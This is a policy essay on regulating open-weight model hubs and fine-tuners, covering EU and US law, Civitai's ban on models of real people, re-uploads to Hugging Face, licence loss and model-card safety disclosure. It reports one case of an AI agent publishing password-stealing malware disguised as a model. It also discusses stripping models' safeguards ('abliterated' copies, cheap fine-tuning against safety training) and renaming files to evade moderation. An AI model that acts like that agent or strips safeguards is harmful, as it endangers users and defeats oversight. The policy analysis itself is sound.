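A model hub does not have a provider's duties under the AI Act for models that other people upload. However, the EU's Digital Services Act applies to any service that stores and publishes users' files for people in Europe, so CEPS goes too far when it calls Hugging Face a platform with "no regulatory mandate".

Under that act, a hub is not liable for an illegal upload it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it does know. It must let anyone report illegal material and give the uploader reasons when it removes something. It doesn't have to search its files for violations. The heaviest duties, such as regular risk assessments, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face reported 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably well below that threshold.

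These duties apply only when another law makes the file illegal, and few laws make model weights illegal. A text model without refusals is generally legal in Europe. Sexual imagery is the main exception. Since 2 December 2026, amendments to the AI Act have banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The ban applies to systems, so a hub could argue that a model file alone isn't one, but that argument would be weak if the uploader advertised the file as a tool for undressing people in photographs.

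In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites that publish users' content to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. Websites must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The duty has applied since May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

Civitai displays pictures that users have made with the models it hosts, so it appears to be the kind of site the law covers. But the law applies to images, not the models that produce them. If someone fine-tunes an image model to depict a particular actress and posts it with a nude sample, she can have the sample removed. The law doesn't require Civitai to remove the model, which can make another such picture in seconds.

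The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply an image generator made or adapted to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) mentions the bill as a targeted measure alongside Britain's separate plans to regulate the most powerful models.

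This offence has no compute threshold, revenue test or exemption for open source, so it covers a fine-tuner with one graphics card as well as a company. It does not cover ordinary image models, which somebody could misuse but which were not made for that purpose. The prosecution must identify the person and prove what the model was made for. The model's name, description or training images may make its purpose obvious, but the purpose of a general "uncensored" model would be much harder to prove.

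### Regulating fine-tuners or the developers before them

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three policies. Governments could regulate fine-tuners directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, or add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and clearer explanations of how ordinary liability law applies.

The main argument for regulating fine-tuners is that they can remove the developer's safeguards. If a law requires a developer to train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, but anyone is allowed to remove the refusals, the law has a large gap. The fine-tuner is also the only person who knows what the modification was for. A regulator could require fine-tuners to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, and could limit these duties to people likely to increase the risk substantially.

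However, fine-tuners are numerous, ranging from individuals to large companies, and most do nothing dangerous. They often know too little about the original model to assess it properly. Rules that a large company could manage might make a volunteer give up, as they nearly did with some Linux distributions. Careless or malicious fine-tuners are also the least likely to complete the required paperwork.

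Original developers are few, well funded and usually easy to find, so they are more practical to regulate than fine-tuners. Williams and colleagues expect some duties on them to be necessary. But developers can't predict every modification, and strict duties could lead them to forbid useful ones. If a developer's safeguards failed, a regulator with no power over fine-tuners could not intervene directly.

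The case for regulating developers has a further weakness when the weights are open. A company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its own machines can inspect their training data and refuse dangerous jobs, but it loses this control once it publishes the weights. Its other options are to try to make the safeguards harder to remove, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or not publish. A strict duty to prevent harmful modification would therefore come close to a rule about which models a developer may release.

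Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties according to principles that include control and foreseeability. The control principle favors placing duties on the fine-tuner once the weights are public, and Teichmann uses it to explain why the Act relaxes the rules for open-source developers. Foreseeability favors leaving some duties with the original developer, because any developer of a popular model can foresee that somebody will strip its safeguards, even if they can't foresee each of 200 new derivatives a day. Teichmann also cites earlier research that calls the point at which a fine-tuner becomes a provider one of the Act's most significant grey areas.

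Williams and colleagues favour guidance for everyone and duties on developers, with targeted duties on fine-tuners if they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems right for most modifications. For deliberate misuse, the British approach looks more promising than any compute threshold, because it depends on what somebody made the model to do. But it might be difficult to extend beyond child abuse images. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to build a model for making those, whereas security researchers have legitimate reasons to remove refusals from a model that writes code.

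CEPS and MacCarthy would put more duties on hubs. CEPS calls them the chokepoint through which the model file passes, and MacCarthy argues that an American ban on a dangerous model could apply to both hubs and cloud companies. Regulating hubs avoids having to find thousands of fine-tuners, but it requires the hub to judge which of three million models are dangerous, which neither the developer nor the regulator may know.

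### People whom no law clearly covers

Re-uploaders have the fewest duties. Under the AI Act, a model is placed on the market when someone *first* makes it available in the EU, so uploading another unchanged copy normally doesn't count. American state laws apply to people who trained a model, not to those who re-upload it. Re-uploaders must still respect the copyright licence and any law that makes the content itself illegal. None of these AI laws clearly forbids a stranger from re-uploading a model that its developer withdrew for safety reasons.

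The law is less clear if the original developer kept the model out of Europe. The guidelines cover a company that sells a product containing the model there, but not a person who only uploads the weights to a hub that Europeans can use. The Act's definition of a provider seems to require having developed the model, which that person did not do.

Converters are in much the same position as re-uploaders. Quantizing a model requires little or no training, so it falls below any compute threshold. Yet a quantized copy can be far more popular than the original, as the Austrian version of DeepSeek's model was. No one is clearly required to check whether the copy's safeguards still work.

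A person who removes safeguards from a general text model is also largely free to publish the result. If the model is very powerful, the Commission could try to treat that person as a provider, but it has not announced that it will. If the person is an unpaid hobbyist, the Commission might also have to show that the release was commercial.

Companies that run other people's open-weight models for paying customers are easier to find. In Europe, a company that offers a chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But a company that only rents out access to a model already on the market is probably not the model's provider, even though it can filter the output and cut off customers.

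## How model hubs and fine-tuners treat the rules they already have

People who host or modify open-weight models have few legal duties, but they already have other rules to follow. Licences set conditions on copying and use, model hubs have content policies, and payment companies can drop sites whose content they dislike. Although these rules aren't laws, they show how hubs and fine-tuners behave when told what they may not do.

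### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, the hub that later blocked British visitors, used to let people share image models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" and separately hand-labelled 15,349 image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They found almost 35,000 models of identifiable people, the great majority on Civitai, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of 2,000 that they examined closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented.

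Civitai already prohibited sexually explicit images of real people, so the researchers looked for signs that a model was intended to make them, such as the word "porn" in its tags or description. Many models had such signs, so the people who uploaded them probably did not expect Civitai to enforce its rule.

By early May 2025, Civitai had indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its content policy. Later that month, it banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act in late April, so Civitai faced simultaneous pressure from the law and payment processors to restrict content.

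Payment processors probably mattered more than the Act, which gave websites another year before they had to remove anything. A processor could cut off Civitai's income at once, and some apparently did. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) mentions Civitai as one site that turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

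Tensor.Art, another site for making images and sharing models, gave in to similar pressure. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted models, tools and posts involving pornography or real celebrities. This went further than Civitai's ban because it also covered pornography that depicted nobody in particular, which is generally legal. A payment company can refuse to do business with a site without showing that anything is illegal.

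### Where the banned models went

Civitai's users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord as soon as they heard about the processors' demands, before the ban. When Civitai announced the ban, it gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. This also gave the archivists time to copy the models. One volunteer tool could move models to Hugging Face in batches.

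Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had been collecting data from Civitai, found that it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, more than Hawkins and colleagues had counted by tag. In July 2025, 404 Media used the researchers' list to trace over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). About one in ten had reappeared on a single hub within roughly two months. The true share was probably higher, since people were still uploading and could have put copies elsewhere.

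Many of the copies had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users had to know about an index that the archivists had built on a separate website. The uploaders evidently expected Hugging Face to remove models that it recognised, and their precautions made the models harder for everyone to find. Casual visitors to Civitai could no longer come across them. The ban therefore probably reduced use, but nobody seems to have compared downloads before and after it.

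A better measurement exists for the images that such models produce. MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images, closed in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums for 48 weeks around that time. They used the forums' sections for other pornography to estimate how much people would have posted in the sections for fake sexual images if MrDeepfakes had not closed. Activity did not fall on any of the three forums, and it rose above the estimates for a prolonged period.

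Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure of MrDeepfakes and the new law moved activity elsewhere without suppressing it. The timing only partly fits this conclusion, because one forum began growing before either event. They also did not measure how many MrDeepfakes users gave up, so their study shows that a good deal of activity continued elsewhere, but not what share of the site's activity moved.

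### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the re-uploaded models. Its content policy prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", but has no explicit rule against models of real people. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might want those for satire. To apply the policy literally, Hugging Face would have to work out what each of the 5,000 models was for.

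Hugging Face had been stricter at least once before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, partly because the terms of service forbade impersonation without consent. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. If that reading of the terms were correct, the company would also have to remove most of the Civitai models.

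Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face whose file names made their pornographic purpose explicit. It also found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the Civitai material, and that one mentioned the archive project in its profile. A Hugging Face spokesperson asked people to report anything that broke the rules. Transformer then sent the company a list of links. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed some of the models but had not banned any of the prolific uploaders.

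Nearly a year later, most of those accounts still existed, though some or all of their content was gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* also found more than a dozen new examples from one user, targeting prominent political figures, including sitting members of Congress. There is no public count of how many of the original 5,000 remain. Hugging Face seems to have removed mostly what journalists pointed out, although its own staff could have found many of the same files through the archivists' public index.

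Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web apps that let people use a model without downloading it. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven of the nine undressed her on request. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also describes Spaces that the researchers set up to see what people would ask for. Of the requests they received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or sexualise someone.

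The researchers reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found that only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked the requests. Senator Maggie Hassan cited these figures in a letter to Hugging Face that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published on 30 July. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in France, the High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator.

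Hassan's letter cites press reports that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it could not technically filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. Hugging Face may be unable to inspect every request, because outside developers write the apps, but it could still test the most popular apps and take down those that fail. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August, and Hugging Face does not appear to have replied publicly.

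Hugging Face can be much faster when the danger is to its own users. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a program that stole passwords and keys, disguised as a language model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Malware is an easier case than a celebrity model, because no legitimate user wants it and nobody has to guess the uploader's intentions. But given how fast Hugging Face responded, a lack of means probably doesn't fully explain a year of partial removals.

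Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face could change the hub's incentives. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform and keep supporting open models from every developer. A payment processor's threat would presumably worry Nvidia far less than it worried Civitai. But regulators might have more leverage over Hugging Face, because its owner would be one of the largest companies in the world, with much other business to protect.

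### Models without safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that somebody has removed the model's safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is only about 0.2% of the models on the site, but the count includes only those whose uploaders labelled them. Popular releases attract many such copies. For example, hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*).

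Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The ban depends on what a model is designed for, and a model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for any of these things. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. The same uploader's other modified models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which users can download after accepting some conditions. Other people's models that advertise the same purpose also stayed up. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one.

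If the name was the reason, uploaders can comply by giving the same weights a blander name. This would be purely formal compliance, and less work than anything the Linux distributions considered. Models with equally blunt names are still available, which suggests that few uploaders have felt the need to do this.

It is unclear what a better rule would be. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, argues that a model without them is only "an answering machine" and that people have harmless reasons to want one. Andrew Arditi, whose research contributed to the technique, feels "a bit torn". The strongest argument on the other side is about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could modify a model themselves, but considers that different from offering finished copies to everyone.

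The stakes are higher than they were a year or two ago because the underlying models have improved. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a copy without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. A hub that removed all 6,500 tagged models would probably inconvenience some security researchers. It would stop only the attackers who could not make or find a copy elsewhere, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

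### Licences that get lost along the way

Licences are the oldest rules that fine-tuners have, and the easiest to study in bulk, because each model's page on Hugging Face has fields for its licence and the model it came from. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these fields to compare 908,449 related models. Its eight automated checks flagged 55% of them for problems such as a missing licence or a licence that conflicts with the parent model's.

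Most of the flags, on 459,745 models, were for missing or unclear information. Another 119,898 models, or 13%, lacked restrictive terms that should have carried over from an earlier model. For example, somebody might fine-tune Llama 3 and publish the result under the Apache licence, without Meta's list of forbidden uses. The next person to download it would have no reason to suspect that Meta's terms still applied.

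The results varied with how people had made the new model. Most of Civitai's celebrity models were adapters, which are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour without containing the whole model.

| How people made the new model | Parent models with no licence listed | New models with no licence listed | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
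| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Quantization | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

Han and colleagues suspect that fine-tuners who have spent money and used their own data come to see the resulting model as entirely theirs. This is plausible, but they did not ask any fine-tuners. The 8% figure understates how often people drop existing restrictions, because the total includes the many parent models that had none.

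Merging causes the most confusion. One merged model in the study listed three parents but had 19 ancestors, at least one of which prohibited commercial use, and its maker may well not have known. The study describes its flags as indications of risk, not legal findings. A blank licence field, for instance, does not prove a breach, since the licence text may be among the model's files.

Applications that use the models seem to follow licences even less. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected information on 1.6 million models and searched GitHub for software that used any of 9,112 popular ones. They confirmed that 136,375 projects called a model in their code. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the model's licence had restrictive terms but the application's licence was permissive. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with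 AI-specific licences, which often forbid certain uses, had a licence of the same type.

Jewitt and colleagues treat these links as violations, which is probably too harsh. A programmer may publish original code under a permissive licence even if the code downloads a restricted model when run. The model keeps its own licence, and the programmer has arguably not distributed it. But many AI model licences require an application to include their terms, so some of these projects are in breach. A difference between two licences isn't enough to show how many.

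Attribution is even less consistent. Research cited in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the designated field. A photographer or author who allowed reuse in return for credit usually couldn't tell which models had used the work. The paper advises rights holders to supplement labels with a contract or with conditions people must accept before downloading, though few uploaders set such conditions.

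### What model cards disclose about safety

A model card is the description that accompanies a model on a hub, and the natural place for a fine-tuner to report whether the original safeguards still work. Hugging Face does not require this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% of them included some safety information.

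The second figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers searched for keywords, such as terms related to information security or biological weapons, and a card can contain the right word without reporting any test. Safety sections often consisted of general warnings, for example that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not say how anyone had checked or under what conditions the safeguards failed. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. The amount depended mainly on the developer, with Meta and Google writing more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

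In this sample, readers often cannot find out where a model's behaviour came from. Developers frequently train on another model's output or use another model to grade answers, and they seldom disclose this in any standard way. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may not know whether its refusals come from the fine-tuner, the original developer or a third model that neither mentions. The sample mixes original and modified models, so it does not show how many fine-tuners repeat the safety tests.

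Only 21% of the model cards referred to an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a fine-tuner could break it without knowing it exists. Even a fine-tuner who knows about the policy might not be bound by it, because most Qwen models use the Apache licence, and Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy cannot take back what the licence permits. They add that American courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a user never accepted and could reach only through a link.

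### Ignored, or hardly enforced?

This evidence could mean that hubs and fine-tuners widely ignore rules and would ignore new laws too. The numbers are large, and some of the conduct was clearly deliberate. The people who moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model" knew they were reversing Civitai's decision and tried to avoid a repeat of it.

But the deliberate cases involve thousands of models, while the licence problems involve hundreds of thousands, and most of those problems look like carelessness. Leaving a field blank saves a few seconds and has never had consequences that a hobbyist would notice. Complying would usually have taken little effort. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that 86% of the conflicts in applications would disappear if the developer chose a different licence. People who gain almost nothing by breaking a rule that is easy to follow are probably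 not thinking about the rule at all.

It is also unclear how many of these rules anyone could enforce. No court has settled whether copyright covers model weights. Chae and colleagues think it probably doesn't, because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, a licence gives the developer little to sue over. There is little evidence that developers have sued fine-tuners for dropping a licence or using a model in a forbidden way.

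Rules had more effect when somebody enforced them. Civitai's own policy had achieved little for years, but the site deleted at least 50,000 models within weeks of a threat to its income. Hugging Face took down some models each time a journalist sent it links. Neither site removed everything, and the surviving copies were with the most determined users, much as strong encryption had been in the 1990s. Most of the evidence therefore better fits the second reading, that the rules are barely enforced and so barely tested. The archivists are an exception, because they responded to real enforcement by working around it.

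This makes the record a poor guide to how the average fine-tuner would react to a law that carries fines. Linux developers took California's age law seriously months before it applied, and nobody has yet given fine-tuners a comparable reason to worry. *Don't Trust the Label* suggests a much milder step, in which Hugging Face would show the upstream licences beside the uploader's own label and warn when they conflict. If most uploaders then corrected the label, inattention would explain most of the missing and altered licences. Clicking past the warning would be much stronger evidence than the current record that they don't care about the terms.

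## Whether the comparison between code and weights holds

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, doubts that any one country can contain open-weight models, because some are already public and anyone can copy them across borders. The history of volunteer software seems to support this view. The argument from software to models has four steps:

1. Mandates on volunteer software seldom took it out of circulation.
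2. This was because copying is free, contributors live in many places, licences let strangers continue the work, and the people responsible were poor or out of reach.
3. Open-weight models share these features.
4. Duties on people who distribute or fine-tune open-weight models will therefore seldom take a modified model out of circulation.

The conclusion is probably true, but it covers only whether a file stays available, and many laws have other aims. Models also resemble volunteer software much more closely after release than before it.

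### Staying available and staying in use

People can still get copies of PGP, DeCSS, youtube-dl, Yuzu and Tornado Cash, but these cases are famous partly because the programs survived. A hobbyist who deletes a little-used program after receiving a lawyer's letter leaves almost no trace. Nobody seems to have counted such cases, so the claim that legal pressure seldom makes software unavailable is based on the programs people remember.

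A program can also stay available while most people stop using it or never start. The US export rules helped keep IPsec encryption out of the main Linux kernel for years, and most people used whatever their system included. Nobody could delete Tornado Cash's contracts, but most of its users left after the sanctions. A mandate on model hubs could work the same way, by changing what people find when they search. Legislators who want fewer people to make fake nude pictures could largely succeed even if every banned model remained online somewhere.

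The software cases also involved few legal threats to ordinary users. The American law behind the DeCSS and Yuzu cases forbids distributing circumvention tools but not keeping a copy. The Tornado Cash sanctions were the exception, since they did threaten users. Britain's proposed offence covers possession of image generators made to produce child abuse images, so the survival of DeCSS is a poor guide to how well the offence would work.

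### Why the copies survived

Free copying probably mattered most in keeping code available after legal action. Yuzu's makers had an American company and a good income, so Nintendo could sue them and they could pay, yet thousands of copies remained after they settled. The licence presumably made no difference to the people who printed DeCSS on T-shirts.

The other features matter more for continuing a program than for preserving it. An open-source licence lets strangers publish improved versions, and if contributors live in many countries, some are usually beyond the reach of any one court. Even so, most forks fail for lack of maintainers. The volunteers who can preserve a copy of a program can often develop a successor too. Almost anyone can preserve a copy of an AI model, but very few people can train a successor.

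### What it costs to train, change and run a model

Volunteers wrote GnuPG and OpenSSH on ordinary computers, but training a capable model from scratch takes far more equipment. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example requires about 6.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the job would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $9 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, would cost about $140 million.

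These are rough estimates, and rental prices vary, but DeepSeek's own accounts are similar. In December 2024, it used the same $2 rate to estimate that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Volunteers have occasionally trained large models. In 2022, EleutherAI, which began as an online group of volunteers, released a model with 20 billion parameters. But a cloud company provided the chips, and a law could have applied to that company. Few places have enough chips for the largest training runs. Gomes cites 2025 data in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Open-weight developers work in several countries, including France, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the computing power they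 need. No agreement between two governments could have covered encryption software in this way, because a programmer in Calgary or Germany could write it at home.

Fine-tuning costs far less. The hospital's fine-tune in the same example would need about 29 chip-hours, or less than $60. Removing safeguards can be even cheaper. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning a closed OpenAI model on ten examples, through the company's own service, compromised its safety training for less than 20 cents.

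The comparison with volunteer software therefore holds well for fine-tuners, who need little money, and poorly for the companies that train the original models, which need a lot.

The hardware needed to run a model is a less reliable barrier. The largest open models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 gigabytes, while a top gaming card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. A user would need at least seven data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would rent them, at about $16 an hour for eight. The cloud company would then have a record of the customer and could cut them off.

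But a model with 27 billion parameters fits on one gaming graphics card when its weights are stored at four bits each, and small models keep improving. Gomes cites a 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. An ability that requires a rented server today may run on a desktop computer in a year or two. A rule that relied on cloud companies to watch for misuse would gradually cover less of that ability's use.

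The encryption cases have no close equivalent to the model hubs either. Most downloads come from a small share of the models on Hugging Face, so a legal duty on that site could affect more users than a duty on any single Debian mirror. It would not remove the copies that people already have.

### Whether old copies fall behind

A weight file works without maintenance, so a model is more like libdvdcss, which still plays old discs, than like youtube-dl, which breaks when a website changes. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, but a user can give it newer documents. Other volunteers maintain the programs that run models, and they would continue to if one model's developer disappeared.

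Old copies quickly fall behind newer models. Volunteers could fine-tune a withdrawn model but usually could not afford to train its successor. But another company would probably release a better one soon. In a 2024 report cited by Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates of 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI expected the gap to close quickly, so it may well be smaller now.

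Open-weight models therefore depend on a few companies continuing to release them. As Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025, the Chinese government might eventually disapprove of these releases. If it stopped them and American companies also kept their best models closed, volunteers could not take over development the way they could have taken over GnuPG. The models already published would still work but would become less and less competitive.

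Ordinary users want a good model, so they would gradually stop using an abandoned one, but a person planning serious harm cares only whether the model is good enough for that purpose. Some dangers shrink over time because software companies repair the flaws that an old model can exploit. The danger from biological weapons shrinks less, since instructions for making a pathogen remain useful until someone develops a defence against it.

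### Average compliance and the worst case

California's age law can work without full compliance. If nine in ten children's devices send the right age bracket, the law has mostly achieved its purpose, and the tenth child's false birth date doesn't harm the others. A rule against catastrophic misuse is different because one person with a copy of the weights could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

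This strengthens the case for duties before release, when the developer controls the weights and can still change the model or decide not to publish it. After release, there is "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. A hub or a fine-tuner may remove one copy if ordered to, but their compliance cannot prove that no others remain.

Casper and colleagues describe several steps developers can take before release, including leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which makes it harder for a fine-tuner to bring out the knowledge later. In one experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and substantially reduced what the model knew about biological threats, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it removes most of a scientific field. It does not reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, and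 one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. It may also work poorly against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Developers can also fine-tune away a model's safeguards, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. Testing the unmodified model may only show how well its refusals work. Developers can also offer the model through their own servers first, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues also discuss training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, but enough fine-tuning can still undo any safeguard.

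Özcan and colleagues propose common standards under which a developer could release a model openly only after showing that its risks were manageable. Each company now decides for itself, and two companies can treat models of similar general ability very differently. In 2025, Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous because it might help someone make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure that risk, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

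### Objections to restricting release

One of the two main objections to restrictions is that open weights do a great deal of good. Microsoft (2026) argued in an open letter that they make advanced AI more accessible and adaptable, and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, note that the release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the state of the art. Gomes points out that only 39 countries have public cloud centres, and only 30 of those have any with the chips that AI needs. For many other countries, adapting somebody else's weights is one of the few ways to have an AI system that does not depend on a foreign service.

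A strict duty before release would eliminate some of these benefits, and how much is lost would depend on where regulators set the threshold. A rule that delayed only the most capable models would not affect most current downloads, because the median downloaded model is small enough to run on a laptop.

The other objection is that restrictions move risk elsewhere. Gomes argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where regulators see less. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancelled the restrictions' effect. Smuggled chips may be scarce and expensive, which would limit what the buyers could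 train.

Gomes would put the controls into hardware instead, with chips that record what they have been used for and limit large unverified jobs. This might help with training runs that take millions of chip-hours, but it would be much less useful against a 29-hour fine-tune. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without the controls would remain in use for years.

Foreign releases also complicate national rules. The US government's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 controlled exports of the weights of large closed models but exempted published ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 12 June 2026, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, the first time it had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. NCUSCR, a US non-profit focused on relations with China, notes that Z.ai and Moonshot released highly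 capable open models at almost the same time. The government later removed the controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, conclude that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. According to a slightly more favourable article in Just Security, controls may delay it. If the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, that delay might be short. A pre-release duty that bound only American developers would have the same problem, because the leading open models are Chinese. Such a duty would need either China's agreement or a market that Chinese developers did not want to lose.

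### What friction can still do

Duties after release may still help against serious misuse. When a hub removes a dangerous model, people need more time or skill to get it. That can change who tries to use the model and how likely each person is to succeed, and the worst case depends on both.

Suppose 1,000 casual users would try to cause a disaster with a model, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and ten determined users would try with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. The expected number of disasters is 0.01 from each group, or 0.02 in total. If hubs remove the model and this stops nine in ten casual users but none of the determined ones, the number of people who try falls by 89%, but the expected number of disasters falls by only 45%.

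Removal has a larger benefit if the model mostly helps beginners. If each casual user's chance of success were 1 in 10,000, the same removal would cut the expected number of disasters by 82%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show how removal can reduce the expected number of disasters even if a copy survives, and why making models harder to get could become more valuable as they make unskilled people more capable.

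Removing a model deters people only if other copies are hard to find. The archivists' index made Civitai's banned models easy to find again for anyone who knew about it. If a similar index existed for dangerous text models, removal would deter fewer of the casual users this argument depends on.

The case for duties after release is much stronger for everyday harms. Many people who would click on an undressing app will not rent a server, install software and search for a hidden file. Each person who gives up may leave one fewer victim, even if others continue.

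### Are weights protected speech?

American volunteers gained another defence in 1999 and 2000, when judges in the Bernstein and Junger cases treated encryption source code as speech under the First Amendment. If weights are also speech, a fine-tuner could ask a court to strike down an American restriction, but this would not help anyone in Europe or Brazil. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Alibaba probably could not use this defence in China, although an American hub or user might.

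The argument against First Amendment protection for weights is that people do not use them to communicate with each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts a short program, which anyone who knows the language can follow, with a list of billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. Weights mainly control what a computer does, so they are closer to object code than to source code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against this protection.

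In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that no human writes the weights. They were defending a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed, and they argue that such a law regulates what a model can do, not what its weights express. They accept that some AI laws, such as a ban on systems that criticise the government, would be unconstitutional.

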